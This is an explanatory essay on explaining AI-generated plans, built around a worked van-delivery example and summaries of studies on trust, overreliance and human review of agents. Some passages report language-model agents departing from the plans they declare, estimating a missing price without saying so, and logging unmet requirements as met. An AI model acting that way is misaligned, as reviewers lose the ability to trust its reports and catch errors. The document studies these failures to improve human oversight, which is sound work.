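# Why explain AI-generated plans: trust, collaboration, accountability and uncertainty

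## What an AI-generated plan is and what it means to explain one

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for sequences of actions leading from the current situation to a goal. Its uses now include warehouses, electricity grids, self-driving cars, air traffic control and healthcare (Sarwar, 2025, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*). Language models have recently become planners too. Given a request in ordinary English, they can write out the steps they will take and then carry them out with software tools.

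Researchers in explainable planning study how to give people reasons for these plans. Four motives recur in their work. People may want an explanation so they can decide whether to rely on a plan (trust), work on it with the planner (collaboration), hold someone responsible for its effects (accountability), or learn how it could go wrong (uncertainty). These purposes require different information, so an explanation that serves one can be useless for another.

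### States, actions and plans

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where a van is, what it carries and what time it is. An action changes one state into another. Most actions have preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and a numerical cost, such as time or money. A goal is a condition that the final state must meet. The planning model consists of the possible states, the actions with their preconditions and costs, and the goal.

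*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a function that takes an action and a state and returns a new state and a cost. A plan is a list of actions ⟨a₁, a₂, …, aₙ⟩ that turns the present state into the goal state, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Policies suit problems where actions have uncertain results, because a fixed list of actions has no instruction for an unforeseen state.

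In a small delivery problem, for example, a van leaves a depot with medicine for two clinics, A and B. The drive from the depot takes 20 minutes to A and 40 minutes to B. The drive between the clinics takes 15 minutes by a bridge or 45 minutes by the ring road, in either direction. Clinic B must have its medicine within 50 minutes of departure and clinic A within 90. The bridge is closed to this van. Unloading takes no time, and a plan's cost is its driving time in minutes. If the van visits each clinic once and does not return to the depot, there are four candidate plans, one for each combination of visiting order and road between the clinics.

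| Order and road | Reaches A at | Reaches B at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then the bridge | 20 min | 35 min | Impossible: bridge closed to this van |
| A first, then the ring road | 20 min | 65 min | B gets its medicine 15 minutes late |
| B first, then the bridge | 55 min | 40 min | Impossible: bridge closed to this van |
| B first, then the ring road | 85 min | 40 min | Both deadlines met |

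The planner therefore sends the van to B first. This plan is the slowest of the four candidates but the only one that works. The dispatcher who receives it thinks the bridge is open and expects the van to reach A at 20 minutes and B at 35. The plan looks absurd to the dispatcher because it takes 85 minutes of driving instead of 35.

### Two kinds of planner

A classical planner finds such a plan by searching an explicit model, usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). As *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains, a PDDL description has two files. The domain file defines the types of object, their possible relations and the available actions. The task file names the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. For the van, the domain file would contain a "drive" action whose preconditions are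 that the van is at the start of a road and that the road is open to it. The task file would record that the bridge is not open to the van. Planning researchers mostly keep advice about how to solve the problem out of these files. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) quotes Drew McDermott's maxim that a model should hold "axioms, not advice". This helps with explanation because a person can read what the van can do without knowing anything about search.

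A language-model agent writes its plan as text. There may be no file that lists the preconditions for driving over a bridge. The agent may have read in an email that the bridge was closed, guessed that it was, or never considered the possibility.

Language models can now match strong classical planners on some planning problems, although several earlier studies found that they plan badly. Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains and gave them to language models and three strong classical planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the best classical planner solved 234, and GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. However, a language model is not guaranteed to produce valid plans, so Corrêa and colleagues had to run every plan from one through a validator, a program that checks whether a plan is executable and reaches the goal. A language model is also not guaranteed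 to find a plan where one exists, and the classical planners needed far less computing power. The test covered only problems where any valid plan will do, and classical planners keep a clear lead when the task is to find the shortest plan.

In that experiment, the researchers also replaced every meaningful name in the tasks with a random string. The classical planners' results stayed the same, because their search doesn't use the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231, but GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152. So a language model's plan can depend on associations with the word "bridge" as well as on the model file's description of this bridge, and an explanation drawn from the file alone could miss the effect of those associations.

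Another difference matters more in practice. A classical planner produces a definite plan, which an ordinary controller carries out step by step, whereas a language-model agent may write one plan and do something else. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of a programming agent whose instructions contained a plan for fixing software faults: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, patch it, and test the patch. The agent's software did not enforce these steps, and how closely the agent followed them varied with the language model it used. With GPT-5 mini, for example, it usually skipped reproducing the fault.

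In that study people had supplied the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) examined plans that agents wrote for themselves. According to the abstract, only 22–45% of runs kept the declared structure on three of four benchmarks, though the detailed results include a lower figure of 12.1% for one model on a set of software repairs. On the fourth benchmark, which involves using websites, 42–68% of runs kept it. Agents were least likely to follow long plans. With one model on household tasks, the share fell from about 50% for plans of four or five steps to zero for plans of eight or more. The test was strict, since a single missing or misplaced step counted as failure, and the three models were open-weight ones well below the best available. Even so, anyone who explains an agent's written plan to a dispatcher should first find out whether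 the agent will follow it.

The two kinds of planner can also work together. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the PDDL files and a classical planner searches them. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a similar approach raised GPT-5-mini's average success on a standard set of planning tasks from 76.6% to 91.6%, though it made almost no difference to Gemini-3-flash, which already solved about 97%. Such systems are attractive for explanation because the PDDL files are an explicit model that a person can inspect. The risk is that the language model writes those files incorrectly. If it wrongly recorded the bridge as closed, the search would still return the 85-minute route, and every step of the reasoning would be valid given the file.

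### An explanation answers a question

Fox and colleagues describe a request for an explanation as an attempt to get knowledge that the questioner lacks and believes the system has. Many supposed explanations don't provide such knowledge. For example, the answer "Because it got me closer to the goal" gives the dispatcher no useful information, since it is true of nearly every step in every plan.

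Chakraborti and colleagues put the question more exactly as "Why this plan?" or "Why not that other plan?", and call the other plan the foil. The dispatcher's foil, A first and then the bridge, is a complete plan. A foil can also be partial. If someone asks "Why does the van never use the bridge?", the foil is every plan that includes the bridge. If they ask only "Why this plan?", the foil is every alternative. The explanation succeeds if it lets the person check that the foil either does not solve the problem or solves it but is no better than the plan on offer. What counts as better also has to be settled, since the dispatcher may be counting minutes of driving while the planner counts missed deadlines.

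People who ask why something was done often leave the foil, the alternative they have in mind, unsaid. *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, a report by Baier, Keane and colleagues on a 2024 research seminar, gives the example "Why did you open the door?", which could mean "instead of leaving it closed" or "instead of opening the window". The participants thought a system might assume that the foil is a small change from what happened, or list likely foils and let the person pick, but they considered the problem hard.

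Once the foil is known, a planner can test it. Fox and colleagues give an example with two planetary rovers, where the plan has Rover 0 collect a rock sample and the user asks why Rover 1 did not do it. They delete Rover 0's sampling action from the model and run the planner again. The new plan takes about 63 units of time instead of 53, so the answer is that the user's suggestion is slower. This answer is correct but incomplete, because Rover 1 does all the work in the new plan and the user will want to know why. The reason is in the problem description rather than in the comparison of plans. Rover 0 cannot reach the soil sample, and only Rover 1 has the right camera for the photograph, so collecting the rock sample is the only job Rover 0 can do.

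The van example has the same gap. Forcing the planner to visit A first produces the ring-road route, which reaches B at 65 minutes, so the short answer is "going to A first makes B late". The dispatcher, who has worked out that B would get its medicine at 35 minutes, will conclude that the planner miscalculated. The explanation also needs to say that the bridge is closed, which the dispatcher does not know. Supplying a fact like this, on which the person's understanding of the task differs from the planning model, is called model reconciliation. Other people know about the bridge but cannot follow the arithmetic through a long plan, and they need a simpler version of the calculation.

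This definition of success is limited because the person verifies only that the plan follows from the planning model, which may be wrong. If the bridge reopened to vans this morning and nobody updated the model, the explanation still meets the definition even though the route is bad.

### What there is to explain, and who asks

The dispatcher wants to know about the plan. Someone else might ask about the planning model (where does the figure of 45 minutes for the ring road come from?) or the algorithm (why did the search spend so long on routes over the bridge?). Chakraborti and colleagues separate these three objects of explanation and match them with three kinds of asker: the user, who receives the plan or is affected by it; the model designer, who wrote down the roads, times and deadlines; and the algorithm designer, who built the search program. Explanations of the algorithm serve the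 algorithm designer, who is usually looking for a fault, while users and model designers need explanations that draw on the planning model.

This division exists because a plan's merits do not depend on how it was found. Given the driving times and deadlines, B first is the right order whether the plan came from a search, a language model or a coin toss. Model-based explanation therefore also works for a language model's plan, provided someone has a planning model to judge the plan against. It shows that the plan is good, but not what actually produced it. An explanation that truthfully reports what produced the plan (a faithful explanation) is separate and harder to get.

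Model designers may also need to know why a planner found no plan. Suppose the designer enters B's deadline as 30 minutes by mistake. With the bridge out of use, every route to B takes at least 40 minutes, so the problem has no solution. Reporting only that the planner failed does little to help the designer find the typing error. One remedy in the literature is an "excuse", a change to the problem that would make it solvable. Here, the excuse could be extending B's deadline to 40 minutes.

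Chakraborti and colleagues count as users both the people who work with a planner and the people its plans affect. Grouping them is harmless for many purposes, but accountability depends on the difference between them. The staff of clinic A wait 85 minutes for a van that could have reached them in 20, and unlike the dispatcher, they can't change the route. They may also want a different sort of reason, one that addresses whether the plan treated them properly.

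### Why plans are harder to explain than single predictions

Much of the research on explainable AI developed around systems that make one judgement at a time, such as a program that labels a picture. A common method for explaining these systems is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that, for a system that acts over time, this method may show which inputs led to a particular action, but not how that action helps achieve the long-term aim or how the system plans to deal with what follows.

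A step in a plan often serves a purpose that comes much later. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did this to keep the network within its temperature limits during the evening peak, when demand would be too high to rearrange the flows. An engineer looking only at the afternoon's conditions would have found the action baffling, because nothing in them called for it. The van's first turn towards B is a milder example, because the van makes it to meet a deadline at minute 50 and because of a road it will reach later.

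Length also makes plans hard to explain. Baier and colleagues note that even a classical plan, which is only a list, can run to hundreds or thousands of steps, so telling a person what the plan is becomes difficult even before explaining why it was chosen. A valid plan of that length is of little use to someone who has to approve it quickly. The reader needs a summary first, and whoever writes it decides what the reader will be able to question.

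Planning also happens apart from execution. The planner chooses the ring road while the van is at the depot, and the van drives it 40 minutes later, when there may be an accident that the model did not allow for. An explanation of the original plan does not cover that accident. The planner may then produce a new plan, which raises new questions. Fox and colleagues list "Why do I need to replan at this point?" and its opposite, why there is no need to replan, which a person asks after seeing something unexpected while the system continues with its plan. A program that labels pictures never has to explain a change of plan, and it has little reason to consider when to give an explanation. A planner does have to decide when to explain, because telling the dispatcher about the bridge is more useful before the van leaves than after it has passed the turning for A.

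### From three motives to four

Fox and colleagues began from three needs that they thought were behind the demand for explainable AI in general: trust, interaction and transparency. They illustrated the need for trust with doctors, who must be confident that a program has a clear rationale before they use it to diagnose cancer. The need for interaction arises when people and machines work as a team, because a person has to understand why the system proposes something they would not have done. Fox and colleagues tied the need for transparency to the law, and to cases where a system decides wrongly or disagrees with a person and someone must find out why. Baier and colleagues' seminar report gives nearly the same list, with "collaboration" in place of "interaction".

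Fox and colleagues thought planning well placed to meet these needs because its algorithms are transparent, at least to the people who program them. But that transparency is of little help to a dispatcher who didn't write the program. They also concede that even a well-understood method can give results that are hard to explain, and give the example of linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best use of limited resources.

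Trust and collaboration carry over from 2017 more or less unchanged. In the van example, trust is at issue when a dispatcher deciding whether to accept the plan asks, "How can I tell whether this route is right or a mistake?" A good answer has to help just as much when the planner is wrong as when it is right. Collaboration is at issue when the dispatcher asks, "Why not go to A first, as I would have done?" The dispatcher knows something about the roads and might improve the plan or correct the planner's information about the bridge.

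Transparency is less satisfactory as a motive, because a company can publish every line of its planning model and still owe nobody an answer. The legal cases that Fox and colleagues had in mind involve accountability, which means that one person is entitled to reasons and another must give them and may suffer consequences if they are poor. Clinic A raises a question of accountability when it asks, "Why did we wait 85 minutes, and who decided that B's deadline came before ours?" The second half can't be answered from the driving times, because somebody chose deadlines of 50 minutes for B and 90 for A, and the planner used both figures as inputs.

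The 2017 list of needs did not include uncertainty. Fox and colleagues mentioned planning under uncertainty only as a source of further questions, such as what a planner observed during execution that led it to a particular choice. The other three motives concern the relationship between people and a planner, whereas uncertainty comes from the roads and from gaps in the model. It still gives people a separate reason to ask for an explanation. Even a dispatcher who trusts the planner completely and agrees about the bridge could sensibly ask, "How much delay can this plan absorb?" The van can absorb 5 minutes in total, wherever on the route the delay occurs. B's deadline alone would allow 10, but the van is due at A at minute 85 and A's deadline is minute 90. A dispatcher could not learn this from the bare instruction to go to B first.

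## Trust and telling good plans from bad ones

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a planner. This attitude differs from reliance, which is whether the person accepts, changes or rejects a plan. A planner's trustworthiness depends on how often its plans are good and on which tasks. A person's trust is calibrated when it matches the planner's trustworthiness, so that it is high where the planner is right and low where it is wrong.

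People sometimes rely on a result they have reason to distrust. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes people supervising a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. A participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website and said that this rather defeated the point, but accepted its work anyway. People may also check a plan they trust. A dispatcher may trust the planner and still check the route, because a late delivery of medicine would be serious.

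*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines over-reliance as accepting a wrong answer and under-reliance as rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right answers and correcting the wrong ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, adds that people have to do this case by case rather than trust or distrust a system wholesale. If a planner is right four times in five, someone who accepts four in five of its plans at random accepts plans at the right overall rate, but still accepts most of the bad ones.

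### The usual argument for explaining plans

The argument from trust is that planners should explain their plans because people will not use plans they do not trust, and explanations raise trust.

The first premise is plausible for someone who is free to refuse. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a common version of it in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, writing that without trust, even technically superior systems may struggle to gain acceptance. But the aquarium case shows that people also use results they doubt, particularly when checking is a nuisance. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of AI and heard that people in a hurry accepted the system's output and examined it less, so a lack of trust was not a barrier to adoption for these users.

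More evidence supports the second premise. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much its users trust it. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people made loan decisions with AI help and then rated their trust. The average rating was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with one fitted to the context and 4.22 with one that people could question. The mere presence of an explanation influenced novices most.

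Explanations of plans can have the same effect. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, showed 100 people a robot's route across three grid maps, with several kinds of explanation. People trusted the explanation "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route" more than the same sentence without its reason. They also trusted a list of every move more than explanations that covered only the moves where the choice mattered. The route was equally good either way, and the researchers suspect that the longer text looked better supported. Every route in the study was the best available, so the experiment could not show whether people would have trusted a bad one less.

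That gap matters because the argument also assumes that more trust is good, a third premise its supporters usually leave out. More trust is useful when the plan is good, but it also leads people to carry out bad plans.

### A hundred plans

An invented example shows how much depends on the missing premise. A planner produces 100 plans, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. Each good plan the dispatcher accepts is worth +1 to the company, each bad plan accepted is worth −5, and a rejected plan is worth 0. Without explanations, the dispatcher accepts 95% of the good plans and 70% of the bad ones. Persuasive explanations raise these rates to 99% and 90%. Discriminating explanations, which help the dispatcher tell good plans from bad ones, leave the rate for good plans at 95% and cut the rate for bad ones to 30%.

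| Explanation | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | All plans accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 14 | 90 | 76 − 70 = 6 |
| Persuasive | 79.2 | 18 | 97.2 | 79.2 − 90 = −10.8 |
| Discriminating | 76 | 6 | 82 | 76 − 30 = 46 |

The acceptance rate is highest with the persuasive explanation, even though it turns a small gain into a loss, and lowest with the discriminating explanation, which has by far the best score. A company that chose between them by counting accepted plans, or by asking dispatchers how much they trusted the planner, could easily pick the wrong one.

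If the dispatcher accepts a share *g* of the good plans and a share *b* of the bad ones, the score is 80*g* − 100*b*. An explanation therefore helps only if any rise in *b* is less than 0.8 times the rise in *g*. The persuasive explanation raised *g* by 4 percentage points, so it would have helped only if *b* had risen by less than 3.2 points, but *b* rose by 20.

With the same acceptance rates and scoring, the persuasive explanation does beat no explanation once more than about 96% of plans are good. If 98 of the 100 plans are good, for example, it scores 88.02, while no explanation scores 86.1. But a dispatcher who approved every plan without reading it would score 88, so with the persuasive explanation the company gains almost nothing from having a person review the plans. The discriminating explanation still does best, with 90.1.

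*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises this problem about real experiments. Several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. But the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so explanations that merely persuaded people to follow it would have produced the same improvement.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

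Much of the wider evidence is discouraging. Fok and Weld cite studies in which simply providing an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of its quality, and others in which explanations made over-reliance worse. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports similar results for 122 questions that a combined human and AI system had passed to people because confidence in the AI's answer was low. The AI was right on 46 of them and wrong on 76. Showing people the AI's leading answers raised their accuracy well above the baseline on the questions it got right, but gave no meaningful gain on those it got wrong. This difference did not appear when people instead worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

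Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is not an unavoidable weakness of human thinking, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. In one, people judged an answer about a passage of text, and reading the explanation was about as much trouble as reading the passage. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, it was reasonable for people to skip the explanation, and we can learn little from these experiments about whether explanations that are easy to check would help.

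Five studies tested this idea by having 731 participants solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people over-relied on the AI just as much with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve unaided, explanations reduced over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to check reduced it further, and so did paying people more for correct answers. The mazes were small puzzles with definite answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a delivery depot, but the studies show that explanations can help people catch errors.

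Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. To support this, they list 29 combinations of study and task. In five of them, the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not. In the remaining three it did, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification when they already knew the results, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be.

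Plans fit this theory better than most AI output does. Finding a path through a maze can take a long search, but anyone can follow a highlighted path and see whether it crosses a wall. The dispatcher can likewise check the van's plan by adding up the driving times and comparing the two arrivals with their deadlines. Finding the plan took more work because it meant comparing four candidates, and the difference would be far larger on a real delivery network.

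This quick check shows only that the plan meets the deadlines if the driving times are right. It does not show that every faster plan fails, which is what the dispatcher doubts, or whether the record of the bridge closure is up to date. The outputs of other AI tasks are even harder to check. If a system predicts that a prisoner will reoffend and lists the factors that most influenced its prediction, nobody can use the list to find out whether the prediction is correct.

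Designers can also push people into checking, for example by making them wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which such measures led people to accept less wrong advice but also less right advice. In the example of the hundred plans, both *g* and *b* would fall. Because bad plans are so harmful there, that could still be an improvement, but it would come from people being more cautious about all plans.

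### An experiment with two planners

Chen and colleagues tested explanations on plans written in PDDL's terms. Thirty participants judged plans for a robot that uses two grippers to move balls between rooms. The plans came from four sources: the classical planner Fast Downward, the language model GPT-4o, GPT-4o with explanations, and GPT-4o with an option to have part of the plan rewritten. Participants saw two plans from each source. Both Fast Downward plans were correct, while each GPT-4o source produced one correct plan and one incorrect one. The researchers paid a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones.

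Participants judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 plans correctly with GPT-4o alone and 1.76 with explanations (p = 0.020, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if explanations had no effect). Trust in the planner did not change significantly. At first sight, these explanations resemble the discriminating explanation in the invented example, which improves judgement without raising trust in general.

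The design does not support so strong a conclusion. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and stated in each one whether the plan was correct. For example, participants read that a plan was wrong because the robot never took a certain ball to the room where it belonged. They accepted or rejected these plans after reading the explanation. With GPT-4o alone, they decided before anyone told them whether the plan was right, so the study compares judgments made with the answer to judgments made without it. The average of 1.76 means that participants still misjudged 12% of the plans after reading the verdict.

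The unchanged trust is also hard to interpret. Half of the language model's plans were wrong, so a rise would have been a bad sign. Chen and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people adjust their trust to a suitable level. That would require trust to go up after the correct plan and down after the incorrect one, and the averages cannot show whether this happened.

The clearest result was that people trusted the classical planner, which was always right, more than GPT-4o. Before they learned whether the plans were correct, their trust averaged 5.68 for the classical planner and 3.97 for GPT-4o on a seven-point scale, so they had noticed the difference in quality themselves. These were short plans about balls in rooms, and people would have less chance of noticing such a difference in plans of several hundred steps.

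The results were more worrying when people could have part of a plan rewritten. Trust averaged 4.45 after the rewrite, compared with 3.85 for GPT-4o alone, while correct judgements fell from 1.52 to 1.38. Neither change was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, people trusted a plan more because they could revise it, even though the same model wrote the revision. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite another study in which involving people in an agent's planning did not produce appropriate trust.

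### People who review agents' work

A language-model agent usually presents a plan, then a log of its actions, then a result. Reviewers seldom read all three. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with seventeen developers who said they supervise agents by spot-checking and using rules of thumb. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and people take fluent writing and citations as signs of accuracy. Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from the plans they declare, which would make the plan a poor proxy.

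Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each to find a better way of showing an agent's work. In the first, people used an existing interface that listed every step. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at a task about an aquarium ended in a wrong answer. The most common error, which happened six times, was that the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three people noticed.

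The second study compared three kinds of summary for finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a prose summary explained the answer with links to evidence, and a specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the prose and 65% with the specification. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price in one of them.

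In the third study, the researchers built the specification into a new display and compared it with the old one. They reported the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), with a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate the effect. They treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. For example, people who had missed an error rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 with the old display and 4.82 with the new one. The difference of 1.18, divided by a standard deviation of about 1.34, is 0.88, which the correction reduces to 0.85.

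| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed the error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With the new display, people who found errors found them faster, but accuracy barely changed. People who missed an error were also more confident that nothing was wrong. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display. With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough. The interval for the difference in speed includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it.

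Misplaced confidence was also common in a larger experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. They gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent to write the code. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a fault that the task's automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

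In 65 of the 71 cases, these people did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum, but much of it could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not show this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 cases, people made only uninformative general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five others, they produced evidence of the fault but did not see what it meant.

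A visible failure made people more careful, though apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when these came immediately after a task the agent had plainly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task the agent did correctly came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only a hint that trust recovers too quickly after one success.

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It turned an agent's finished work into a graph that people could explore, with each step's inputs and outputs. The 20 participants, all regular users of AI agents, correctly judged whether the agent had done its job in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%). In one task, the agent should have written lists of books to three sheets of a spreadsheet, and the error was visible because the graph had only two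 branches. The graph helped less when the agent mistook a fictional place on a job applicant's CV for somewhere in Europe, because the graph's structure couldn't show that the place didn't exist.

This may explain why a graph did well here and a flowchart did badly for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. An overview of the process can expose a missing or misdirected step, but it can also make a mistake inside a step harder to see. Participants also did better when they compared sources, such as the original request and the output (right in 17 of 23 sessions), than when they looked only at the final output (right in 1 of 10). However, every task contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore measured only *b*, the acceptance of bad work, and could not show whether the graph also makes people reject good work.

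### What an explanation needs to contain

A statement about a plan, such as that it passed a check, helps someone tell good plans from bad ones only if it is less likely to be true of a bad plan than of a good one. Suppose that all 80 good plans in the example pass a check and that 18 of the 20 bad ones pass too. Accepting every plan that passes then scores 80 − (5 × 18) = −10. If only 6 bad plans pass, the score is 80 − (5 × 6) = 50. Accepting every plan that passes is worthwhile only if more than four of the 20 bad plans fail the check.

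For the van, an explanation built on this principle might read as follows. The record of past deliveries is invented.

> The van reaches B at minute 40 (deadline 50) and A at minute 85 (deadline 90), and uses only roads recorded as open to it. The bridge is recorded as closed, but nobody has confirmed that today. The driving times do not allow for current traffic. The plan is weakest at A, where it has 5 minutes to spare. Of the last 200 plans with two stops, 188 met both deadlines.

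The explanation begins with the constraints the planner checked and gives the figures so the dispatcher can repeat the check. The statement "all constraints satisfied" would take longer to verify, because the dispatcher would first have to look up the deadlines and driving times. The maze experiments suggest that this extra effort determines whether people check at all.

The explanation should next list what nobody has checked, because a general warning is not enough. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants at the start that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and they still missed most of the silent defects. The researchers propose that future systems point out which requirements remain untested, but they have not tried this. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues valued the list of assumptions, and one praised the specification because only it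 showed what the agent could not find. In the van example, the unconfirmed closure is the item most worth checking by phone.

An explanation should identify the plan's weakest point because people check only part of a plan. In the study of the new display, participants often checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A dispatcher who has one minute to check the plan should check the ring road, because the arrival at A has the least slack.

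The dispatcher can use the planner's record to decide how suspicious to be of a plan before looking at its details. With a gain of 1 for a good plan and a loss of 5 for a bad one, accepting a plan is worthwhile only if the chance that it is good exceeds five in six, or about 83%. A record of 188 good plans in 200, or 94%, is well above that. The planner in the invented example, at 80%, is just below it, so a dispatcher who knew nothing else should reject all of its plans. An accurate probability for the particular plan would be more useful than the planner's overall record.

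The record must come from similar tasks. GPT-5 did much worse when Corrêa and colleagues replaced the meaningful names in their tasks with random strings, so a language model's success on familiar problems can overstate how well it will do on unfamiliar ones. A record of two-stop deliveries is likewise weak evidence of how well a planner will handle a route with twelve stops.

This information is useful only if it is correct, and a planner that has made a mistake may also report that it has not. The new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's own log recorded as met. The ticks were wrong whenever the log was, and the researchers suspect that they helped to make people confident when they had missed errors. The report of what has been checked should therefore come from something other than the planner, such as a validator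 or a person who rings the highways office about the bridge.

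## Collaboration and a shared picture of the task

In collaboration on a plan, either side may change it. The dispatcher can reorder the stops or correct the record of the bridge, and the planner can respond with a new route. Approving a finished plan is a narrower job, because the dispatcher can only say yes or no and needs to know whether the plan is good enough. To change the plan, the dispatcher also needs to know how its parts depend on each other, since moving one stop can make a later delivery fail.

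A sound plan can look wrong to someone who has a different mental model (different beliefs about the task or about what the planner can do) or who cannot search as far ahead as the planner. If such people are free to change the plan, they may damage it unless they learn why the planner chose it.

This argument assumes that the planner is right. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues point out that a plan can also surprise people because the planner missed a better one. An explanation that led someone to drop a correct objection would make the joint plan worse. A good method of answering questions must therefore be able to show that the person is right.

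### Answering "Why not A first?"

Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, describe a method that treats the question as a change to the planning problem. It has six steps:

1. The person asks a question about the plan, such as "Why not A first?"
2. The software turns the question into a constraint, here "visit A before B", and adds it to a copy of the planning model.
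3. The original planner solves the altered problem.
4. A validator checks the new plan against the original model, so that the comparison is with a plan that would really work.
5. The software shows which actions stayed, which went and which are new, along with the difference in cost.
6. The person accepts the answer or asks another question, which can build on the new plan.

If B's deadline is fixed, the third step finds no route for the van, and the dispatcher learns only that visiting A first is impossible. It is more useful to set the deadline aside, find the best route that visits A first, and report which condition it breaks. That route uses the ring road and reaches B at 65 minutes, 15 minutes too late. Brandão and colleagues built a planner for robot movements that gives similar answers. When the robot could not grasp a water tap, the planner reported that the task would be possible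 if there were no limit on movement between successive points of the path and the target were moved 0.15 metres.

The method can also produce useless answers. In Cashmore and colleagues' main example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry put two pallets on shelves in about 20.0 units of time. Tom drives away from a shelf where a pallet is waiting, and the user asks why Tom does not pick it up. When the software forces this action into the plan, Tom lifts the pallet and puts it straight back on the same shelf, and Jerry collects it later. The new plan takes 23.5 units. This tells the user how much time a pointless action adds, which is not what they asked.

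The user then insists that Tom deliver the pallet. In the resulting plan of 21.5 units, Tom drives to the destination shelf, scans it, and comes back for the pallet. He makes this detour because the planning model's rules do not let a robot scan a shelf while holding a pallet or unload onto an unscanned shelf. The comparison lists the changed actions but not these rules, and Cashmore and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show the causes behind the plans.

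*Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, by Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), describes four possible results of forcing a planner to include a person's action. The planner may undo the action, return to the original plan by another route, reach the goal in a completely different way, or find no plan. Forbidding a return to the earlier state prevents the simplest kind of undoing, but it does not guarantee that the action serves a purpose in the new plan. Cashmore and colleagues suspect that no constraint added in advance can guarantee this.

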